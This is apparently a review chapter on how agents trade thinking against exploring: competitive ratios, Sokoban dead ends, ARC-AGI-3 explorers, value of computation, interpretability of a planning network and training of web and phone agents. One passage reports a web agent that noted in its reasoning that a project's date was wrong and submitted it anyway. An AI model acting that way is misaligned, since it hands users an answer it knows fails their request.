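Depth-first search has no finite ratio if the corridors never end, because the searcher may pick the wrong one and never turn back. With two endless corridors, a better strategy is to go one square into the first, return, go two squares into the second, return, go four into the first, and keep doubling. In the worst case, the exit is just beyond a point *t* squares away where the searcher turned back. The searcher then goes 2*t* squares into the other corridor and returns before finding the exit. The failed outward trips add up to less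 than 4*t* squares, or less than 8*t* with the return trips. The final walk is the shortest route, which is slightly longer than *t*, so the total is always less than nine times the shortest route.

Some environments have no such limit, even when the agent can retrace every step. *Multidimensional online robot motion* considers a spherical robot that learns the shape of its surroundings only by moving through them. In three or more dimensions, every strategy can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best route. Assuming a fixed amount of clearance around the robot makes the problem manageable again.

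*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes a similar comparison for people playing unfamiliar computer games. For each level, it takes the fewest actions anyone needed on a first attempt and the fewest needed by someone who already understands the game. The difference measures how many actions even the best newcomers used to explore and learn the rules.

### Moves the agent can't take back

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes onto target squares in a warehouse but can't pull them. For example, a room might be five squares wide and two high, with a box in the middle of the top row, the worker directly below it and the target in the top right corner. The worker can finish in four moves by stepping left, stepping up and pushing the box right twice.

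Suppose the worker instead goes round to the other side and pushes the box one square to the left. The worker can undo this in five moves, four to walk round the box and one to push it back to the middle. A second push to the left puts the box in the top left corner. It can never move again, because the worker would have to stand inside the left wall to push it right, or inside the top wall to push it down. The puzzle needed only four moves, but the agent can now make any number of moves without solving it, so the ratio of moves made to moves needed has no upper limit.

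An agent that knows the rules and sees the target can avoid this by thinking before it pushes. But if the target is invisible and could be in either top corner, the two versions of the room look the same until the box reaches a corner. A strategy that follows fixed rules will therefore fill the same corner first in both, which will be the wrong corner in one of them. A strategy that never fills a corner fails in both, and one that picks a corner at random fails half the time. In *Online Search*, Weinman asks students to think about a textbook claim based on this reasoning, that "no algorithm can avoid dead ends in all state spaces". If the room had a restart button, the worst case would be nine moves, counting the restart as one, and the ratio would be 2.25.

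Korf's guarantee for LRTA* excludes one-way moves into positions from which the agent can't reach the goal, so it doesn't extend to Sokoban. In *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Doyle and colleagues (2018) tested how much this matters in practice by running a descendant of LRTA* in two simulated environments. In one, the agent had to cross a grid full of moving obstacles. In the other, it drove a vehicle that could change its speed only gradually. Even when the program could examine 1,000 positions before acting, it could not keep the agent safe. In the driving task, the heuristic made things worse because it favoured positions nearer the goal, where the vehicle was likely to be going too fast to stop.

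Their remedy is to check in memory, before the agent makes a move, that it could still get to safety afterward. The user specifies which states count as safe, such as standing in a bunker that obstacles can't enter or having come to a stop. In one version, the program searches a fixed number of steps ahead, *k*, for a safe state and prefers moves that it has found can lead to one. In the driving task, this makes the vehicle safer but slow, because it keeps the speed at or below *k* − 1. A faster vehicle couldn't stop within the distance that the program checks. A more elaborate version, SafeRTS, reduces computation by checking only the moves that look promising.

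Cserna and colleagues found that the new methods did far better than the conventional one. But the agent can't necessarily finish the task from a safe state, and an agent in a bunker may simply stay there. The check also depends on the world model being right about which moves are irreversible. The agent can't learn this by trying a move it can't undo, so it has to know already or find out elsewhere, for example in a copy of the environment. In the room with the invisible target, the agent wouldn't know which corner to avoid even if it understood perfectly how boxes move.

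### A program that explores unfamiliar games

In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) describe an agent that does most of its trial and error by making moves in the game. They tested it on six games from a preview of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The screen has 64 × 64 squares in 16 colours. Some games use four arrow keys, while in others the player can click on any of the 4,096 squares. The player learns that it has succeeded only when the next level begins.

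The agent can't use LRTA* in the ordinary way, because it doesn't know what the goal looks like and so can't estimate the distance to it. Instead, it looks for actions it hasn't tried. One part of the program divides the screen into patches of a single colour, so the agent needs to try only one click per patch. It ranks the patches in five groups by how much their size, shape and colour make them look like buttons or objects. It also covers up what is probably the status bar, since a changing step counter would otherwise make every screen look new.

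The other part keeps a graph in which each distinct screen is a point and each action is an arrow from one screen to the next. At each step, if the current screen has untried actions in the groups the agent is considering, the agent picks one at random. If not, it takes the shortest known route to a screen that has some. When it can't reach any, it includes the next group. The agent plans its routes in memory, but it never predicts what an untried action will do. Unlike LRTA*, it makes each move to learn what an action does or to reach a screen where it can, and it completes a level when one of these experiments happens to succeed.

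With 4,000 actions per game, the program solved 10 levels of the three private games, which the organisers had kept back for the final evaluation. An agent acting at random solved six, and one that used the language model GPT-4.1 to write code for playing the games solved five. The graph seems to have been essential. On one game, a version that preferred untried actions but had no graph for finding its way back to them did slightly worse than a version that clicked on patches at random. In eight-hour runs, the full program solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels across all six games.

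The number of actions needed rose steeply on later levels. In one game, the program typically needed 124 actions for the first level and about 3,200 for the second, and it never solved the third. That level gives the player's key a colour as well as a shape, which multiplies the number of different screens to explore. The benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, acknowledge in *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) that some of the preview games were open to brute force. In the official evaluation, the explorer used 278,158 actions to complete 12 levels, about 23,000 per level. The GPT-4.1 agent used 11,890 to complete five, about 2,400 per level. The GPT-4.1 agent received the higher score, 8.04% against 3.64%, because the score compares an agent's actions with the number people need.

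The winning entry, StochasticGoose, completed 18 levels. It used a small neural network that learned which actions change the screen. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks with no effect before it learned where clicking was useful. Unlike the explorer, it could apply what it had learned to screens it had never seen. Language models have also improved considerably since GPT-4.1. ARC Prize (2026) announced three winners at the first milestone of the following competition, and one was a successor to StochasticGoose built around a language model that writes code. Its developers attributed their gains to better models and the ability to process images, and found that hand-made tools made the agent worse.

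Rudakov and colleagues acknowledge that their explorer would fail if the same action could have different results or if the screen didn't show everything relevant. The explorer also benefits from the games restarting a level when the player runs out of steps, because a mistake like pushing a box into a corner ruins at most the rest of one attempt. Restarts also caused its main failure in the official evaluation. Because of a bug, it didn't record that it had tried an action if that action triggered a restart. When such an action was the nearest one still marked untried, the explorer went back and took it again, restarting the level each time. It solved 12 levels of the private games in that evaluation, compared with a median of 16 when Rudakov and colleagues ran it again.

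## Choosing between more thinking and the next move

Korf's programs looked the same number of moves ahead before every move, however easy the choice was. An agent can do better by deciding each time whether to think further or move. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated each search step as a decision and valued it in the same units as the results of real moves.

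### What a further thought is worth

A thought is useful only if it can change what the agent does. Suppose the move that looks best to an agent is worth 10 points and another move is worth 8 on average. One more thought lowers the agent's score by 0.5 points and has a 30% chance of showing that the other move is worth 14. If it does, the agent switches and gains 4 points. Otherwise the agent keeps its original move and gains nothing. The average net gain from the thought is 0.3 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.7 points, so the agent should think before it moves.

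In general, the value of a thought is:

V = E[ maxᵢ μᵢ′ ] − maxᵢ μᵢ − c

μᵢ is the agent's current estimate of move *i*'s worth, μᵢ′ is its estimate after the thought, E averages over the thought's possible results, and *c* is the cost. In the example, the expected worth of the agent's choice rises from 10 to 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10 = 11.2, a gain of 1.2, or 0.7 after subtracting the cost. The rival's average is 8, so it must be worth about 5.4 in the other 70% of cases. Finding that out would improve the agent's knowledge but gain no points, because the agent wasn't going to choose the rival.

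In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent stops thinking when no computation has a positive value, and takes the action that currently looks best. In the example, it should move at once if the penalty for a thought is more than 1.2 points.

Russell and Wefald simplified the calculation by valuing each thought as if it were the last one before the move, although they showed that this assumption doesn't hold in general. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) explain that the assumption makes an agent stop thinking too early, because it often takes more than one thought to change a choice. Suppose the agent needed two thoughts to learn the rival's worth, each with a penalty of 0.25 points, and learned nothing from the first. The one-step calculation values the first thought at −0.25, so the agent would move at once and miss the 0.7 points that the two thoughts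 would have gained. The one-step calculation never makes an agent think for too long, because Hay and colleagues proved that whenever it favours thinking, the full calculation does too.

Even with this flaw, Russell and Wefald's program for the board game Othello soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips only lines of play that can't affect the result. Their program examined significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from how Russell and Wefald's program chose which positions to examine.

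There is also a limit on how long an agent should expect to think. Hay and colleagues proved that, under the best policy, the average number of thoughts is at most the expected gain from knowing everything divided by the points deducted for each thought. If the rival action is worth either 14 or 5.4, knowing which is worth 1.2 points, so at half a point per thought the limit is 2.4 thoughts. A single decision can take much longer than the average. Suppose one action succeeds half the time, and the agent can simulate another that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each failure halves them, so one of each returns the odds to where they started. If the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too, since the points already deducted can't be recovered.

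### What an experiment is worth

An exploratory action, like a thought, has value because what the agent learns may change its choice. If the agent could find out the rival's worth by running a test that deducts 0.5 points, the test would also be worth 0.7 points.

The cost is different if the only way to find out is to make the rival move. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (2013), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, count the cost of such an experiment as the reward that the agent gives up by not taking the action that looks best. They value trying action *a* at:

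VPI(a) − ( maxₐ′ E[q(a′)] − E[q(a)] )

VPI(a) is the value of perfect information, the average gain from learning exactly what *a* is worth. E[q(a)] is what the agent expects *a* to be worth now, and the maximum is over all available actions. In the example, perfect information about the rival move is worth 1.2 points, and making that move gives up 10 − 8 = 2 points. The experiment is worth −0.8 points, so the agent shouldn't do it. It would be worth more if the agent could reuse the result. If the same choice came up twice more, the agent would give up 2 points and gain 2.4.

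Most experiments don't provide perfect information. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) points out that an agent usually gets an observation that is only correlated with the state of the world. The sandbox tests of the date module, for instance, couldn't rule out the billing job. Looking only one step ahead can also make an experiment seem less useful than it is. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that this gives a very limited view of what some actions could teach an agent.

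Trying a bad move usually does more harm than thinking about it. Hay and colleagues note that the computation needed to simulate a move usually doesn't depend on how good the move is, whereas actually trying a move has real consequences. They criticised Go programs for overlooking this difference. To choose which moves to simulate, the programs used a method designed for something like slot machines with unknown payouts, where every bad choice loses money. The method simulates moves that look poor too rarely, and it has no rule for when to stop thinking and move.

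The downside of an irreversible action includes everything the agent can no longer do afterwards, such as finish a Sokoban level once a box is stuck in a corner.

To calculate any of these values, an agent must estimate how likely a thought or an experiment is to change its choice, and making that estimate also takes computation. Training may make the calculation unnecessary if agents that think at the right moments earn more reward.

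### When reward alone teaches an agent to think

Model-free reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, without giving the agent an explicit world model. It isn't obvious why this would produce thinking, since a thought earns no reward and doesn't change the world. Hanna and Corrado (2025) studied this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using what they call a thought MDP. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that sees the state of the world, acts and collects rewards.

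In a thought MDP, the agent also has a thought state. At each step it takes either an ordinary action, which may change the world and earn a reward, or a thought action, which changes only the thought state. Each step multiplies the value of later rewards by γ, a number slightly below one, so a thought action makes later rewards worth less by delaying them.

Hanna and Corrado prove that an agent with the best possible policy would never think. If it thought *k* times and then acted, it would get only γᵏ times the value of taking the same action at once. Thinking can help only an agent whose policy is still imperfect. A round of training will make such an agent think if:

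γ · v(s, τ′) > q(s, τ, a) for every ordinary action *a*

Here *s* is the state of the world, τ is the current thought state and τ′ is the thought state that thinking would lead to. The left side is what the agent can expect if it thinks first and then follows its present policy. The right side is what it can expect if it takes action *a* first without changing its thought state. Suppose γ is 0.9, the best action from τ is worth 0.3, and the agent's present policy is worth 0.5 from τ′. Thinking first is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is more than 0.3, so training will favour it. This resembles Russell and Wefald's calculation, with a gain of 0.2 from a better choice and a loss of 0.05 from the delay.

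Reward can therefore produce thinking only if the agent already behaves better in some thought states than in others. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent has to reach the end of a corridor. At first, it tends to walk away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. After one round of training, the agent switches to the better thought state and then walks to the goal. After four rounds, it no longer switches when it is close to the goal, and after ten it never switches.

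The proof that the best policy never thinks assumes that a policy can contain the right action for every situation. Real networks are too small for that, and Hanna and Corrado suggest that thinking may be more useful to an agent with limited capacity. They also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks, and that no rewards are negative, since an agent might otherwise think just to postpone a penalty.

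To test whether language models meet the condition, researchers asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. Every model did much better when the prompt also contained the intermediate sums. Qwen2.5-7B went from 5% correct to 96%. But the researchers had worked out these sums themselves, which left the models with only one addition to do. The experiment shows that the right text in a model's context improves its answers, but it doesn't show that the models would have produced that text on their own.

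In their other experiment, which is closer to real learning, a small network moved around a five-by-five grid and could also output the letters A and B, which had no effect on the grid. Hanna and Corrado first trained it to imitate an agent that went to the lower right corner after an A and to the upper left corner after a B. Then they rewarded it only for visiting both corners in that order. It learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. A network without the earlier training never learned the task.

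A third network had the earlier training but couldn't output the letters. It also learned the task, but much more slowly. Hanna and Corrado found that ordinary moves could have the same effect as a letter. For instance, after two or three steps down, the network tended to keep going towards the lower right corner.

### A network without a built-in planner

In Sokoban, an agent can also use its moves as thinking steps. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play the game with model-free reinforcement learning, without a world model or a search procedure. The agent in *Thinker* (2023), by contrast, takes imagined steps in a learned world model before each real move in the same game.

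Guez and colleagues' network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. At every update, or tick, a layer recalculates each square's numbers using those of the square and its neighbours, plus a summary of the whole board. The most studied version has three layers, which run three times for every move. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can continue a calculation while the agent walks.

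Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent built to simulate possible futures. The DRC had trained with four boxes, but its performance dropped by only 3.5% with seven. They also made the DRC stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. This raised its success rate by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, whereas a simpler network with memory didn't improve. Nothing on the board changed during those steps, so the benefit must have come from the extra ticks of computation.

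These results don't establish that the network plans, because it might have learned many rules of thumb that happen to work better with more ticks. Ruling this out required looking inside the network.

### Reading the plan and changing it

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence what it does. They trained a DRC of their own and examined its memory with linear probes. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal numbers. It gives each possible answer *k* a score:

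lₖ = wₖ · g

Here *g* is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for a square, and wₖ is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for answer *k*. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. One probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off the square, and another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each had five possible answers, the four directions and "never".

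A probe with so few weights can't solve Sokoban by itself, and probes that looked at the board instead of the memory did far worse, so the network must have represented its future moves in memory. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions for all squares as arrows, they mostly saw connected paths from boxes to targets. While the agent stood still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

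A network could store such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues also changed the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights to the memory of selected squares (g′ = g + wₖ), marking the short route as "never" and the first step of the long route with the correct direction. When they did this in the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random weights of similar size. In levels where a box rather than the agent had two routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

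These levels were simple and made by hand. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and tested it on hard levels from the standard collection. Their probe could predict more than 90% of box pushes 50 steps in advance. But changing the network's memory to send a box in a particular direction worked only 49% of the time on average. The success rate was 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without leading to an obvious dead end. When they stopped interfering with a plan, the network usually returned to a better one.

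The same method was much less effective with the agent's own steps, at 7% on average. The network seems to plan mainly in terms of where the boxes will go. It is harder to steer on hard levels than on the handmade ones, perhaps partly because it avoids pushes that would make the level unsolvable, as a planner should.

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of their network saved throughout early training. Extra thinking time reliably helped only the copies whose memory contained well-formed plans. This makes it less likely that the plans are a by-product of some other skill.

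### Walking in circles to gain time

The DRC sometimes walks in a loop, returning to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. They proposed that the network does this to get more computing time before it pushes a box, since every step gives it three more ticks. The network loses 0.1 points per step in their version of the game, so training should have removed the cycles if they had no benefit.

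The cycles can't be a way of gathering information, because the agent sees the whole board from the start. They also differ from a Tetris player's extra rotations, which save computation, because a cycle only gives the network time to do more of it. That can be worth the price. Stepping away and back costs 0.2 points and solving the level earns 10, so the detour pays if it raises the chance of success by more than two percentage points. (Training also discounts later rewards by 3% per step, so the necessary improvement is somewhat larger.)

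If this explanation is right, the network should walk in circles when its plan is poor. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the quality of the plan with the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

*P* is the share of the probe's predictions that are correct, and *R* is the share of the actual pushes that it predicts. Each step in a cycle was compared with a step at the same point in another game where the agent wasn't walking in a circle. On hard levels, the plan scored 51% at the start of a cycle and 68% at the comparison steps. During cycles, the score improved by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 otherwise.

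The difference at the start is good evidence that cycles occur when the plan needs work. The difference in the rate of improvement is less convincing, because a plan that starts at 51% has more room to improve than one that starts at 68%. The comparison also doesn't show that the network walks in circles in order to improve its plan, since a network with a poor plan might do so without any benefit.

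Taufeeque and colleagues therefore gave the network the time a cycle would provide, but without the movement. Making it stand still for six steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, they waited until the agent was about to begin a cycle and made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps, which is the median solution length on the ordinary training levels.

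The original network had no idle action, so Taufeeque and colleagues retrained it with one. They kept the penalty for a move at 0.1 points and set the penalty for an idle step between 0.05 and 0.1. The network idled more often when the penalty for idling was smaller, but the total number of steps it spent on cycles and idling stayed roughly constant or fell slightly. It seems the network needed a certain amount of time and got it in the way that carried the smallest penalty. If it had idled only because the penalty was small, the total should have gone up. Some cycles remained, and Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction are accidental.

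The network doesn't always take enough time before acting. Forcing it to idle for six steps at the start raised its success rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. In the levels it could solve only with these extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them. However, the success rate fell slightly beyond 16 idle steps.

The benefit of extra time also changed during training, growing and then stabilising on hard levels but slowly shrinking on medium-difficulty ones. Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the network was getting better at judging when to think. Another possible explanation, based on Hanna and Corrado's corridor, is that a network with better habits needs less thought on familiar kinds of level.

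### How the network extends and drops its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan and found that they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory has 96 channels, each of which stores one number for every square, much as a digital image stores the amount of red at every point. They identified 59 of these as path channels, which record where boxes or the agent will go. If a box-right channel has a high value on a square, a box that reaches that square will probably go right.

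Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced it by 41.3%.

The network begins by marking short path segments next to the boxes and the targets. At each tick, it extends them by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights that continue a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn it, so paths tend to turn only when they can't go straight. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop paths from going through them. The same weights that extend a path also carry negative values back along it. This erases the path's last few squares and lets another path develop, which is a form of backtracking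 in memory.

When two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher value wins. Separate long-term channels store pushes the agent will make later, so a plan to push one box rightward across a square doesn't interfere with an earlier plan to push another box downward across it.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. Directly editing the box channels redirected the agent in 86% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% they had achieved with the probe. When they made the extension weights 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They also found the extension weights and the competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately.

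### Whether this is a search

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) define search as generating several plans, which may be incomplete, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't do this, because they found no sign that it represented several plans at once and couldn't find a value for each plan in its memory. The thinking time a level required also didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They acknowledged that the network might be searching in a different way.

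Bush and colleagues were more inclined to call it a search. In some of their examples, the network planned an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. In others, it changed which box would go to which target, or extended several paths at once. They compare this to a search that works from both ends in parallel. But they based the comparison on looking at individual levels, so we can't tell from it how often the network works like this.

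The 2025 study answers one of the earlier doubts by showing that the network can hold alternatives and choose between them. In a level with two equally good routes from a box to a target, both routes appeared in the network's memory at the first tick, and one suppressed the other within the next two steps. When the researchers removed the weights responsible for the suppression, both routes remained.

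It is less clear that the network chooses by comparing outcomes. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in the path channels work somewhat like estimates of reward, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't reflect the length of a path, even though the agent loses points with every step. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers were able to use this to make the agent take the longer one. In the level with two equal routes, a built-in bias towards down over right broke the tie.

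They also found only part of a world model. The extension weights encode which square a box or the agent will move to, and the negative values encode that neither can pass through a wall. Nobody has shown that the network predicts how the whole board would look after a plan. The network does seem to search for routes, since it proposes path segments, drops the ones that fail and chooses among the rest. Under the 2024 definition, it would also have to select routes by their predicted outcomes, and the evidence for that is weak.

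Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a system that has learned in training to pursue a goal through its own internal reasoning. The label depends on treating the values in the path channels as the network's measure of success. They note that this measure would differ from the training reward, because it ignores the penalty for each step, but that the difference is harmless here.

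The network's method also has a limit that a complete search would not. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on long zigzag corridors. It solved every level up to 15 × 15 squares and failed every larger one, no matter how many idle steps they gave it. The plan probably fades before it reaches the far end, since stronger extension weights later helped with long paths. On those larger levels, another idle step would have taken time without improving the agent's next move.

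## Language-model agents that explore before they commit

The Sokoban network sees the whole board, so walking in a circle only gives it more time to compute. A language-model agent usually sees only part of the information it needs, such as one web page or one file, and has to act to find the rest.

### The ReAct loop

In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The model writes a short thought, takes one action, reads the result and thinks again. This is the standard loop for interleaved agents, and Codex's loop has the same basic form.

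Suppose an agent in a text-based household game is holding a cup and has to put an apple on the table. A shortened run might look like this:

| Step | Kind | What the agent writes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought | Apples are often in the fridge, so I'll look there. | |
| 2 | Exploratory action | Open the fridge | It contains only milk. |
| 3 | Thought | The counter is the next likely place. | |
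| 4 | Exploratory action | Go to the counter | There is an apple here. |
| 5 | Goal-directed action | Take the apple | Nothing happened. |
| 6 | Thought | I'm holding a cup. Maybe I can carry only one thing. | |
| 7 | Goal-directed action | Put the cup on the counter | The cup is on the counter. |
| 8 | Goal-directed action | Take the apple | You have the apple. |
| 9 | Goal-directed action | Put the apple on the table | Task complete. |

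The labels give only the main purpose of each step. Step 4 also brings the agent closer to the apple, and step 8 also tests the guess in step 6. The first two thoughts rely on what the model learned about kitchens during training, and the third relies on something that happened in this kitchen.

The loop sets no steps aside for exploring. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Look Before You Leap* that this encourages agents to act on what they learned in training before they know enough about their environment.

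### More thoughts or more steps

An agent can spend extra computing time on longer thoughts or on more steps. Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking vs. Doing*, argue that longer thoughts only reorganise information the agent already has. An agent booking a hotel can reason at length about one listing and never learn that the next page has a better one. If two websites have shown the agent the same pages so far, it has no basis for reasoning differently about them, however long it thinks. More thought can't reveal tonight's room price, though it can bring out knowledge from training or a consequence the agent had missed.

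To compare the two, they ran a small open model, Gemma 3 12B, on 62 tasks from WebArena, which has working copies of a shop, a forum, a map service and other sites. The agent could take up to 30 steps, although most tasks need about six. It completed 23.8% of the tasks when it wrote a thought before each action and 14.8% when it didn't.

They then had the agent use more tokens in three ways, tokens being the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In the first, they told the agent to wait and think again before each action, up to four times. In the second, the agent proposed three, five or seven actions at every step and took the most common one. In the third, they asked the agent to check again after it declared the task finished, which often led it to take more steps. For each method, they plotted the success rate against the total number of tokens per run.

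Checking again raised the success rate to at least 28%. With longer thinking, the success rate levelled off at about 26%, and voting on actions helped least. An agent told to think again changed its action only 15% of the time, mostly by doing the same subtasks in a different order.

This is weak evidence for acting over thinking. With 62 tasks, the difference between 26% and 28% is one or two tasks. A request to check again also prompts more thought, not just more action. In one example, the agent had stopped because it saw the right address in an address book. When it checked, it realised, without needing a new fact, that the task was to change the address. Too many checks also made the agent replace correct answers with wrong ones.

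### Lengthening the runs during training

In the same study's training experiments, Shen and colleagues let the agent attempt tasks, kept the successful runs and trained the model to imitate them. With a limit of five steps, the agent learned quickly but then got worse, and it often stopped before using all its steps. With a limit of 20, it learned slowly. Successful long runs contain many useless steps, and training at first reinforced going back and clicking random links along with the useful steps.

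Their method, test-time interaction (TTI), therefore starts with short runs and lengthens them:

hᵢ = min( h₁ · i, hₘₐₓ )

Here hᵢ is the maximum number of steps allowed in training round *i*. With h₁ = 10 and hₘₐₓ = 30, the limits are 10, 20 and then 30 steps. The evaluation covered all 812 WebArena tasks and 427 tasks from WebVoyager, which uses real websites.

| Training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
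|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Always up to 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Always up to 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI, from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit from the start gave worse results than no training, so room to explore isn't enough by itself. Under TTI, the agent went back and started new searches more often after the step limit rose, and its thoughts became shorter. In one run, it had to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and 50 reviews. It met a pop-up it couldn't close, tried a second recipe that gave no baking temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met all the conditions. Earlier in training, it kept retrying the first recipe.

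Exploring hurt performance on some sites. TTI reached 48.3% on Amazon and 45.2% on GitHub, compared with 74.1% and 70.9% for training with ten steps. The model was already familiar with these sites, and the agent sometimes left them to search Bing instead of using their filters. In another run, the task asked for a software project created in 2022. The agent found one from 2021, wrote in its reasoning that the date was wrong, and submitted it anyway. More steps wouldn't have helped, because the agent had already identified the wrong date.

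### Three ways to train exploration

Simply telling an agent to explore often makes it perform worse. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) told agents to try alternatives whenever they reached an unfamiliar state. The agents' success rate on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, fell in eight of the twelve combinations of model and training method tested.

In their own method, exploration-aware policy optimization, the agent fills in three separate fields at each step. One contains what it wants to find out and which actions might reveal it, another is a running memory, and the third is the action it takes. Besides rewarding success and correct use of the fields, training adds a reward for useful exploration, which in simplified form is:

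R = max( q(m), γ² · q(m + s′) )

Here q(m) is a learned estimate of how well the agent's current notes support success from where it is, and q(m + s′) is the estimate after adding the newly seen state s′. The factor γ, slightly below one, appears twice because the agent needs one step to see something new and another to use it. If γ is 0.9 and the current notes score 0.5, exploring increases the reward only if the new notes score more than about 0.62. This resembles the value of information, except that a network learns the estimate from how runs turn out.

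The agent must also be able to return to an earlier state. If it opens the wrong menu and gets stuck, the run fails and training penalises the exploratory step, even if the agent learned something from it. Hua and colleagues therefore first trained the agent on actions that had actually restored the previous state. They also compared each action only with others taken in the same state and at the same visit count, since an exploratory step earns less than the final step that uses its result. Without this grouping, exploration increased early in training and then collapsed. The approach is better suited to actions that can be undone, such as opening a menu or web page, than to irreversible ones, such as sending an email.

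In *Look Before You Leap*, the agent explores before it knows the task. It gets a fixed number of steps to look around, writes a summary of what it found, and then receives the task along with the summary. For each training environment, Ye and colleagues list the places, objects and possible actions that a good explorer should discover, and they reward exploration by coverage, the fraction of the list that the agent finds. They use one exploration run for every five task runs, and reward the task runs for success as usual.

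Without the coverage reward, training on tasks made agents worse at exploring. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, found 28.5% of the items on the lists before this training and 18.8% after it. Ye and colleagues also gave the explorers' notes to a separate copy of Qwen3-4B that did the tasks. With notes from the small open models, its success rate was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower than it had been without notes. Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% of the items with no special training, and its notes raised the success rate by 8.6 points.

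Training with both rewards improved success even when the agent skipped the exploration phase. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate rose from 68.4% to 70.9% without that phase and to 73.1% with it, so about half the gain did not depend on exploring first. The training also requires someone to write or generate a list of what there is to find in every environment used.

The third method is for rules that the environment never states, such as the rule in the apple example that the agent can hold only one thing. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) divides the agent into an actor, which runs a ReAct loop, and a thinker. Every six steps, the thinker reads the history and writes a summary, a guess at the rule behind recent failures, and a new plan. The actor then continues with this text in its context, and never goes back to an earlier state to try another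 branch.

Thoughts are hard to score directly, so Chen and colleagues score what happens after them. They start partway through a task, after a weak model has made some moves, possibly bad ones. The thinker writes several alternative thoughts, and an actor that isn't being trained continues from each. A thought earns 1 if the actor makes measurable progress and 0 otherwise. Each training run contains only one thought, because training collapsed with more than six.

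The trained thinker raised LLaMA3-8B's average progress score from 27.8 to 46.7, while an untrained model of about the same size raised it only to 30.3. Runs took about 1.4 times as long as with plain ReAct. But on a set of planning puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the thinker than without it.

| Method | When the agent explores | What training rewards | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | During the task, with steps back | Success and useful notes | 72.0%, against 56.4% for the best earlier training method (8B models) |
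| Ye and colleagues | Before the task | Success and coverage, in alternation | 73.1%, against 68.4% for training on tasks alone (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Chen and colleagues | During the task, without steps back | Progress after a thought | Progress score of 54.3, against 40.9 without a thinker (Qwen2.5-7B) |

These figures can't be used to rank the methods, because even the starting scores differ between studies. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 54.4% of tasks in the household game ALFWorld in one study and 68.7% in another.

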